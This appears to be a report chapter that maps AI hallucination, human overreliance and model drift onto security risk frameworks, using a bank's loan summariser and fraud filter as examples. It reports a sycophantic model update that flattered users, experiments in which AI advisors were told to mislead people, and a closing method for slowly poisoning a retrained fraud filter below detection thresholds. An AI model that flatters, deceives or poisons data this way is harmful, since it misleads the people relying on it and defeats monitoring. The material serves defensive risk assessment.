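Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that models have not simply memorised the published part. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, at 54, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%.

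Artificial Analysis calculates that last figure by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Argon therefore gave a wrong answer in 4% of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not in 4% of all cases. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by refusing almost every question it can't answer. On the first version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

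The published figures are enough to estimate how two of the leading models handled the questions and how they would rank under different penalties.

*Arithmetic from the AA-Omniscience v1.1 scores, rounded*

| | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or answered in part | 10% | 37% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 68 | 59 |
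| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Fable answered more questions correctly, so it scores higher when answers are graded only as right or wrong. But it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Carbon looks like the safer choice for a lending department, where a false statement can lead to an unjustified refusal, although the test gave neither model any loan files to work from.

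Developers publish their own results, under conditions they choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It reports substantially fewer errors than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in everyday use because the cases are unusually difficult. The selection may also bias the comparison towards Astra, because if some of the flagged conversations came from Sol, the test includes questions that Sol had already got wrong.

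Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on factual questions in several languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the system card, reports that the model answered 12.1% of them incorrectly and marked 55.2% as "unsure". If all the other answers were correct, the error rate can be given as 12% of all questions, 27% of the questions the model answered, or 18% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is Artificial Analysis' definition. In another test, with questions built on false assumptions, the model rejected the assumption 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

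Artificial Analysis now checks for errors against a source in its version of a legal benchmark by the firm Harvey. The benchmark has 120 private tasks, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This scoring is much closer to how a bank would judge a loan summary than an average score over thousands of trivia questions. The bank will still have to measure the hallucination rate on its own files, because its documents and instructions differ from those in any public test.

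### Where the mapping to security frameworks fails

Four features of hallucination make it a poor match for the security frameworks, and they are not equally important.

First, the system is working as its makers built it. When someone poisons the training data or hides an instruction in a document, an investigator can compare the system with its intended state and find the difference. The loan summariser that invents a bankruptcy is already in its intended state. Training reduced its penalty for wrong predictions as intended, and the bank installed the right version and approved the prompt.

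No one crosses a security boundary either. The model has permission to read the file and to write the summary. The access logs for the summary with the invented bankruptcy look the same as those for a correct one, so the bank's intrusion monitoring has nothing to detect.

Hallucination also occurs at a rate, whereas a vulnerability report describes a particular defect and the steps that reproduce it. If a tester reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave the date 3 July, the developer may get 15 June when trying to reproduce it. If a model invents something in 1% of loan summaries, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no inventions, so a clean batch is weak evidence that the model doesn't invent things. A report would be more useful if it gave a limit on the rate, such as "fewer than 1 in 200 summaries, on files like these", but neither ATLAS nor NIST AI 100-2 has a field for this.

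Finally, no patch eliminates hallucination. A developer can teach a model one birthday it doesn't know, but it still won't know the others. Search helps because the model can look up facts it never learned. However, Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive, and that search may do little for mistakes such as miscounted letters. This is the weakest of the four reasons, since no patch eliminates prompt injection either. It matters more to the people who decide which reports to pay for.

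### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, so its terms show which flaws a company will treat as security problems. Under its terms as of November 2025, OpenAI's security programme paid between $200 and $6,500 for most vulnerabilities, with a maximum of $20,000. It excluded model hallucinations, in line with the company's policy on CVE numbers. OpenAI's stated reason is that safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", which matches the earlier distinction between a rate and a defect.

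The examples of hallucination in OpenAI's bug bounty rules include a model that pretends to reveal secrets and a model that pretends to be a computer running code. Neither resembles an ordinary false answer, such as an invented bankruptcy. OpenAI seems to have been thinking of people who mistake a made-up password for a leaked one and ask for a reward. The rules still exclude ordinary false answers, because anything about the content of prompts and responses is out of scope unless it has a further, verifiable effect on the security of a service. That exception could apply if the model revealed a real password.

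In 2026 OpenAI added a separate, somewhat broader bounty for safety problems. The company may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If a model invents a bankruptcy and the applicant loses a loan, the error could meet the first condition. It would rarely meet the second unless the tester could trace it to a specific fault, such as a step that mixes up two customers' files, and the bounty would then be for that fault.

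These are one company's terms, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could not afford to pay for every false sentence its product writes. The exclusion reflects what is practical to reward, and is not evidence that hallucination is harmless or that nobody is responsible for it.

### When the missing check is the weakness

The argument so far understates the responsibility of the people who build applications. A bank that installs a loan summariser in 2026 knows that language models invent things, and it can measure how often this one does so on its own files. If it then sends the summaries to loan officers without checking them against the application form, it has left out a safeguard that it knew it needed. Engineers would call that a design flaw for any other component with a known failure rate, even if the component itself works as built.

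This answers several of the points above, because a missing check is a single defect in a particular application, and a reviewer can find it by reading the design. The bank can fix it by requiring the summariser to cite the line of the form behind each statement, and blocking any summary in which a cited line doesn't exist or doesn't support the statement. If the bank's policy requires accuracy, CWE-1426 can cover such a case. The security relevance is clear when an attacker can exploit the missing check, for example by registering a software package whose name a coding assistant has invented.

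The argument is strongest when the output does not match a supplied source, because the application can compare the two. It is weaker for errors of fact. A general chatbot asked about an obscure person may have nothing reliable to check its answer against. The most its developer can do then is make it abstain more often, which also withholds some correct answers. Even for summaries, the check will miss some invented statements and block some correct ones, so the bank has to decide how many of each it can accept.

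The bank should therefore give the missing check its own entry in the register, listed with CWE-1426. Hallucination should keep a separate entry, linked to the first as a match by control. Once the bank adds the check, it can close the entry for the weakness. The hallucination entry stays open and should record the share of false summaries that still get past the check.

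## Overreliance: a failure of the person and the system together

Suppose a summary with an invented bankruptcy gets past the bank's automatic check. Whether the applicant loses the loan then depends on the officer who reads it. One officer might open the application form and find the mistake, while another might sign the refusal without checking the form.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is something people do, which is different from the trust they feel. An officer may distrust the summariser and still sign because forty files are waiting. A survey of how much staff trust the tool therefore can't show how often they accept its mistakes.

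Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them, is one cause of overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the term to research on aviation. Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject correct output. For example, a loan officer might dismiss the system's correct report of a bankruptcy and grant a loan that the bank's rules forbid. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do as much harm.

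### Two rates and the errors they produce

Researchers measure the two failures separately:

Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Underreliance rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

Suppose a model does 100 tasks, each with two possible answers, and gets 20 wrong. Its users accept 12 of the wrong answers and reject 16 of the 80 correct ones, so the users and the model together make 28 errors. If the users accepted only 4 of the wrong answers, the total would fall to 20 with the same model. The table adds two other kinds of user.

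*Illustration: one model, four groups of users*

| Users | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Errors in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first observed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 |
| Better at spotting wrong answers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20 |
| More suspicious of every answer | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 28 |
| Accept everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 |

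Neither rate is enough by itself. The suspicious users cut their overreliance from 60% to 20% and still made 28 errors, because they rejected more correct answers. The total number of errors can also mislead, since people who accept everything make as few errors as people who check fairly well. With this model, one percentage point of underreliance causes four times as many errors as one point of overreliance, because there are four times as many correct answers to reject. A bank may still care more about overreliance if an unjustified refusal is the worse mistake.

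The arithmetic assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, which is a safe assumption only when there are two options. It also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. To identify those people, some researchers ask for an answer first, then show the advice and count how many people switch. Text from a language model is harder to score because an officer can accept a summary's income figure and reject its bankruptcy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output remains in the user's final version.

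### Why people accept wrong output

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven reasoning questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were not.

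Participants consulted the assistant on about half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone, averaging 77 against 65 on a 100-point scale. The 79.8% overreliance rate probably includes some people who would have given the same answer on their own, because the assistant's wrong answers were the intuitive ones.

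People probably accept wrong output partly because a model can state a fabrication as fluently and confidently as a fact. In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 psychology students answered two-option reasoning questions and then received AI advice on five they had felt sure about. Some could discuss each question with the model for up to five minutes, while others saw only a single line naming an answer.

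The students had answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advice on it was always wrong. The conversations moved 42% of them to the wrong answer, compared with 17% for the single line. The researchers had told the model to persuade the students and allowed it to make false claims, so it argued harder than a loan summariser would when it makes a mistake.

The same experiment tested whether a good record lowers vigilance. The advice on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong, and some students learned the correct answer after each question. Of those students, 67% accepted the final wrong answer in conversation with an advisor that had always been right, compared with 21% when the advisor had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Jones and colleagues also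 found that reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. Loan officers seldom see such evidence, since an applicant who is refused a loan because of an invented bankruptcy may go to another bank.

Just having an answer on the screen makes people less willing to admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, choosing a model that nearly always got the questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it.

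In another study, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect also occurred when people hadn't asked for help. When the advice appeared automatically, as a loan summary does, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. Because the questions were chosen to make the model fail, these results show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often they encounter them.

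Checking also takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that automation bias grows as output becomes harder to verify. Even when each check is easy, finding an error can take a long time if errors are rare. If opening the application form takes two minutes and one summary in 100 is wrong, an officer spends 200 minutes on checks for each error found. If the model improves to one error in 1,000, that rises to more than 33 hours. Officers then have a good reason to check less, and some of the benefit of the better model is lost. In the earlier example, if the model's errors fell from 20 to 10 but users accepted all 10, the number of accepted errors would fall only from 12 to 10.

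The evidence that time pressure worsens overreliance is mixed. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Those participants followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit, so time pressure did not noticeably increase acceptance. It did make people worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one. In an analysis of all three experiments, people who consulted a wrong assistant under time pressure did so in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without it. A short limit on a puzzle also poorly reproduces the conditions of a long day spent reviewing loan files.

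### What the remedies change

A remedy should reduce overreliance without causing as many errors through underreliance as it prevents. The table shows both rates, calculated from the results of two sets of experiments. The figures from Shaw and Nave cover only the questions on which participants consulted the assistant.

*Effect of three remedies on both rates*

| Remedy | Source | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
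|---|---|---|---|
| Show the separate assessments behind the advice | Mishra and colleagues | 58.1% → 64.2% | 30.2% → 25.3% |
| Explain the advice | Mishra and colleagues | 60.0% → 62.3% | 30.1% → 25.4% |
| Pay for correct answers and give immediate feedback | Shaw and Nave | 80.0% → 57.7% | 12.4% → 7.8% |

Explanations seem an obvious remedy for overreliance, because a person who sees the reasoning should be able to spot a flaw in it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, and some saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data.

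Both additions made people accept more correct advice, but neither made them better at recognising wrong advice. The separate verdicts increased overreliance, apparently because people took agreement between the two as proof, although the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement did not indicate that the advice was right. Overreliance also rose slightly with explanations, but that could be chance. With both additions, participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by following the AI every time.

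Expressing uncertainty can make people more cautious, but they may become more cautious about correct answers too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an online experiment in which 400 people did logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighted words the model was unsure about, and answers that only implied their conclusion. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people choose when to rely on the model. In some conditions, participants became more confident after a bad choice. A warning on a loan summary helps only if it appears more often on false summaries than on true ones, which a permanent disclaimer can't do.

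Another remedy is the cognitive forcing function, a prompt that makes people think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such prompts on 214 people who used AI for writing tasks and first saw the AI's plan for the text. One group was asked to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and a second was asked what would happen if a key step changed. A third group got both prompts, and a fourth got neither.

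The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort, but users found the what-if question more helpful. Combining the two appeared not to help and may have done some harm. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the most effective prompts often frustrated people. A bank that chooses between prompts by staff preference could therefore easily pick the less effective one.

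Payment with feedback worked best of the remedies in the table, and it improved both rates. In that experiment, with 450 participants, each correct answer earned 20 cents and a lottery entry, and people learned at once whether they were right. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time when they consulted the assistant. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but there is some reason to think money alone does less. Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. Correct answers among people with AI rose only from 10% to 17%, compared with 33% for people who had the same stakes and no AI.

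Feedback is expensive because somebody has to know the right answer soon after the decision. For loan summaries, that means paying a second person to compare files with their application forms. The bank could do this for a sample, but checking every file would use up much of the time the summariser saves.

### Overreliance in incident reports

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to find out how often overreliance contributes to reported harm. They gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, covering all kinds of AI, and asked whether people had relied on a system without adequate checks or supervision. They counted an incident only if all three models agreed, which gave 147 incidents, or 11%.

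One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels, and matched those labels on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues call this moderate and consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but not to support stronger claims about numbers.

The true share could be much higher. In the sample, the researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents the models had labelled negative and in 26 of the 37 they had labelled positive. Applying these proportions to the whole database gives about 310 incidents, or 23%. This estimate is shaky because the paper says that half of the sample came from positive labels, which would be 50 incidents, not 37.

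The classification also depends on which part of an event you look at. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent citations supplied by a language model. This is hallucination in a study that sorts incidents by what the model did, but overreliance in one that sorts them by what the lawyers did. Both labels are correct, so a risk officer shouldn't add counts from the two kinds of study together.

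### Where the mapping fails

The person who accepts wrong output is usually outside the system that a security framework describes. The CVE rules cover products, and a loan officer isn't part of one. STRIDE diagrams usually show users as outside parties who exchange data with the system. A bank could sensibly draw the boundary around the whole lending department, so that the unread application form would count as a failure inside the system. But a wider boundary doesn't add an attacker, so the ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 columns would stay blank.

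The harm also depends on who reads the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

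Since the product was simulated and the errors were planted, these figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. But they show why one severity score can't describe a wrong suggestion, so a catalogue entry for overreliance has to specify the users and the task as well as the model.

Finally, the security team does not control most of the remedies. The product's designers can put the relevant line of the application form beside each statement in the summary, so that checking takes seconds. The lending manager can reduce the number of files per officer, and trainers can show staff which kinds of statement the model tends to invent. If the register lists the head of security as the entry's owner, that person is responsible for a risk they can do little to reduce.

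A threat can depend on a human mistake and still map to a security framework, as phishing does. A phishing message tricks somebody into revealing a password or approving a payment. It works only if a person accepts something false, just as an invented bankruptcy does harm only if an officer accepts it. Yet ATLAS includes phishing as a technique, because the sender is an actor with an intent and a method. Ibrahim and colleagues made the same distinction when they told their three models to exclude scams and other cases in which someone used AI to deceive a victim.

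Users can find it hard to tell honest error from deliberate deception. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed an AI advisor to mislead students. The students could tell that the advisor was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. A bank therefore can't rely on its officers to report whether a false summary was an accident or the work of an attacker.

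Phishing and overreliance can share some safeguards, so it is reasonable to match them by control. A rule that a second person must approve large payments works against both a forged invoice and a wrong recommendation. Other defences against phishing don't work against overreliance. Staff learn to look for a strange address or an unexpected attachment, but a false loan summary comes from the bank's own system, in its usual place and format.

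Many companies test their staff by sending them harmless phishing messages and counting how many people click. A bank could usefully adapt this practice by planting a few false summaries among the real ones, counting how many the officers accept, and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. This would measure the overreliance rate and give officers feedback they otherwise lack. The bank would have to withdraw the planted cases before any letter went out. It should also count the correct summaries that officers reject during the test, because the easiest way to catch every planted error is to reject more summaries overall.

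## Model drift: performance that changes during deployment

When a bank tests its fraud filter, its loan summariser and its officers, the results may no longer hold six months later, even if the bank has changed nothing.

### What can change

Let x stand for what a model receives, such as the details of a payment, y for the outcome it should predict, such as fraud, and f for the model. Its error rate is

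error = Σ P(x) × P(y|x) × [f(x) ≠ y]

where the sum runs over all inputs and outcomes. P(x) is how common an input is, P(y|x) is how likely an outcome is given that input, and the bracket is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Only the bracket depends on the model, so the error rate can rise while the model stays exactly the same.

- **The inputs change, P(x).** Suppose a fraud filter misjudges 1% of in-person payments and 5% of online ones. If 10% of payments are online, its error rate is 1.4%. If online payments grow to 40%, it is 2.6%, although the filter has not become worse at judging either kind.
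- **The outcomes change, P(y).** Suppose criminals move on to another bank, and fraud falls from 1% of payments to 0.2%. The filter still catches 90% of fraud and still blocks 2% of honest payments. But only 8% of the payments it blocks are now fraudulent, down from 31%.
- **The relation changes, P(y|x).** Interest rates rise, and applicants with the same income and debts as last year's become more likely to default.

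In real cases, P(x) and P(y|x) often change together. When honest customers move online, P(x) changes, and the share of online payments that are fraudulent falls, which changes P(y|x). A filter that learned to treat online payments as suspicious will then block too many of them.

Language models add two more kinds of drift:

- **A silent model update** replaces f. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. It began restoring the earlier version three days after completing the rollout.
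- **A change around the model** alters what f receives. The operator may edit the standing instructions (the system prompt), somebody may replace a lending manual that the model searches, or loan officers may start uploading scanned letters instead of typed forms.

With ordinary software, a customer can test a new version before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a hosted model can change while its version and address stay the same, so the customer may have no new version to approve.

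Catalogues use drift terms inconsistently. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses "concept drift" for any change in the data distribution, whereas Huwyler lists concept drift and data distribution drift as separate threats. Two entries with the same title may therefore describe different events. Huwyler's other three drift threats are upstream data changes, changes in user behaviour, and feedback loops in which a model's decisions affect the data it later learns from. None of the five clearly covers the case where a supplier replaces the model.

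### The population stability index

Credit departments have looked for drift since long before language models. They use scorecards, simple models that turn an applicant's details into a probability of default. The usual check is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current applicants with those from when the bank built the scorecard. An analyst sorts both groups into bins and calculates

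PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of applicants used to have low debt, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%:

- Low debt: (0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.0535
- Medium debt: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- High debt: (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.0839

The total is about 0.137. As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this result warrants a closer look. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. If the shares had moved to 30%, 30% and 40%, the PSI would be 0.241, which is a large change under the 0.2 threshold but not under the 0.25 one.

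The PSI also depends on sample size. With ten equally full bins and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of nearly 0.1. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, so analysts can test whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. But du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that in large samples, even trivial shifts can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants, a shift of half a percentage point from low to high debt is significant, but it would hardly matter to the bank.

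A more basic limitation is that the PSI, used this way, compares only the inputs. The table assumes that the scorecard was accurate at launch, when 2% of applicants with low debt defaulted, 5% with medium debt and 10% with high debt.

*Illustration: the index and the scorecard's accuracy*

| | Low / medium / high debt | Default rate in each group | PSI | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
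| At launch | 50 / 30 / 20% | 2 / 5 / 10% | 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Applicants change, P(x) | 35 / 30 / 35% | 2 / 5 / 10% | 0.137 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Risk changes, P(y\|x) | 50 / 30 / 20% | 4 / 10 / 20% | 0 | 4.5% | 9.0% |

The index rises when the applicants change, even though the scorecard still predicts defaults correctly. It stays at zero when the risk of default doubles and the scorecard predicts only half the true number of defaults. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which a debt-collection scorecard looks stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for customers to pay.

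They also describe a harmless shift in the data, in which a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for marketing. If a scorecard treats several recent checks as a warning sign, every applicant now looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

### Late and missing outcomes

Detecting a change in P(y|x) requires comparing predictions with actual outcomes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank accepts 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. It should see about five defaults, but it has to wait a year to count them all, and it keeps lending based on the model's predictions in the meantime.

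Even then, the number of defaults may not show whether the risk has changed. Suppose the bank investigates if it sees ten or more defaults. If the true risk is still 5%, the bank has about a 3% chance of a false alarm. If the risk has doubled to 10%, the bank has only about a 55% chance of noticing. It could get a clearer answer from a larger group of customers, or a faster but rougher one from early missed payments.

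The bank never learns some outcomes. It can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a customer whose honest payment is blocked may use another card. These missing outcomes are the ones that would show that a filter has become too strict. They can also create one of Huwyler's feedback loops, because a bank that retrains its scorecard only on accepted applicants gets no new data on the people it turns away.

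### Testing a hosted model with fixed prompts

There are also few outcomes to check a loan summariser against, but a tester can detect an unannounced update without knowing the right answers by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the responses.

Drift is hard to detect because responses vary even when the model hasn't changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares whole sets of responses. It makes 800 short requests, converts the responses into lists of numbers and calculates the distance between this set and an earlier one. It then mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and counts how often the random halves are at least as far apart as the original sets. If this rarely happens, the model's behaviour has probably changed.

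In controlled tests, the monitor caught changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its reply. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many model providers, returned these probabilities. (An endpoint is an address through which software uses a model.) The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's visible output. It uses prompts for which two possible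 first tokens are almost equally likely, so even a slight change in the model can change which one appears. The researchers tried this method on 131 endpoints.

All three methods detect changes in responses but can't show whether the responses have become worse, so a bank still needs test files with known correct summaries. It also needs the PSI or something similar, because a fixed set of prompts can't show that the applicants have changed.

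### How often hosted models change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because anyone can keep a copy. The researchers counted only very large jumps, so the number of smaller changes may be much higher. They also had no independent confirmation of the changes. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details.

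Whether a model's performance changes during deployment can depend on which company hosts it. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several providers. Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout, while nearly every check at DeepInfra detected a change. In December the monitor flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

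A dated model name doesn't guarantee a fixed system either. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They recorded the code OpenAI attaches to a response to identify the configuration behind it. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223.

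A new code may reflect a difference in hardware or software that has little effect on the output, so GPT-4o's behaviour did not necessarily change 37 times. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes across 19 OpenAI endpoints, although their test would have missed small ones. Still, the codes show that a dated model name doesn't prove that today's system is the one the bank tested. OpenAI has deprecated the code and leaves it out of its newer interface.

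Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who in 2022 found significant shifts in a third of the commercial machine-learning services they tested. The three researchers later reported large changes in the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That study openly compared different versions, so its results show how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but not that anyone updated a model without announcing it.

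### Degradation that tests missed

Two incidents at Anthropic show how long a decline can go unexplained, even inside the company responsible. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests on 5 August 2025. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September.

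Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The second incident affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster, and disclosed this in the product. A bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Finally, a new line in the system prompt limited response length. Several weeks of testing found nothing wrong with that line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

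None of these changes affected the API that other companies' software uses to access the models. A bank that tested the API with fixed prompts would not have detected a problem, even if its own programmers were getting worse results from Claude Code. The bank therefore has to test the complete application its staff use, including the system prompt and the document search.

OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update also failed. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for excessive agreement and released the update. Outsiders can't check every detail of the two companies' accounts, but neither company had much to gain from admitting that its tests had missed the problem.

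### Where the mapping fails

When the central bank raises interest rates, the scorecard's predictions can become outdated even though nobody has changed the model. An investigator would find that the model file still matches the approved copy. Restoring a backup, a normal response to tampering, would therefore bring back the same outdated predictions.

The failure may also have no definite start. Huwyler calls drift "a chronic condition rather than an acute attack". Suppose the default rate starts at 4.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. A bank that tolerates 5% will date the failure to the fifth month, and one that tolerates 6% will date it to the fifteenth. If an incident report requires a start date, the date given will reflect the bank's tolerance.

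A silent model update fits security frameworks more closely, because someone altered a component at a particular time, but the altered component is hard to identify. Ristea and Mavroudis contrast hosted models with the software in CVE records, where customers can use a version number to check whether they have the affected product. If a provider changes a model but keeps its name, the bank can't tell from a report that "the model" invents bankruptcies whether its current system has the problem. Similarly, a favorable audit of last month's configuration may not apply to this month's.

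A missing monitor, like the missing check on loan summaries, should have its own entry in the risk register. But installing a monitor doesn't stop interest rates from rising, so the bank has to keep the drift entry open and record how much decline in performance it accepts, how quickly it expects to notice a decline and how it will respond.

### Telling drift from slow poisoning

Criminals can influence a fraud filter that retrains on recent payments. They can make many small, harmless payments in the pattern they plan to exploit and wait until the bank records them as legitimate, so that the filter learns to accept that pattern when it is next retrained. Honest customers who start shopping in a new way can leave very similar records. If either group shifts the percentages of payments in three bins from 50/30/20 to 35/30/35, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.137, because the formula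 uses only those percentages.

A more sophisticated monitor has the same limitation if it uses only the data. When poisoned data look just like the data an honest change would produce, no calculation on them can tell the two apart. Criminals will seldom imitate honest customers perfectly, so there may be clues. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* observes that attackers adapt to the deployed model, whereas most drift detectors treat drift as unrelated to the model. A cluster of new payments just below the filter's blocking threshold is therefore suspicious. But honest customers can also create such a cluster, for example by splitting large payments after the filter has blocked them.

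Attackers can also poison data during a genuine change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned data that slow the model's adaptation by contradicting the real change, and poisoned data that exaggerate the change. An alarm could then result from both the genuine change and the attack.

An attacker can also avoid detection by changing the data gradually. Suppose the bank compares each month only with the month before, and an attacker moves three percentage points of payments a month from the first bin to the third. After five months the shares have gone from 50/30/20 to 35/30/35, but no monthly PSI has exceeded 0.007. Comparing every month with the launch data would reveal the full shift of 0.137, though the bank would still have to find out who caused it.

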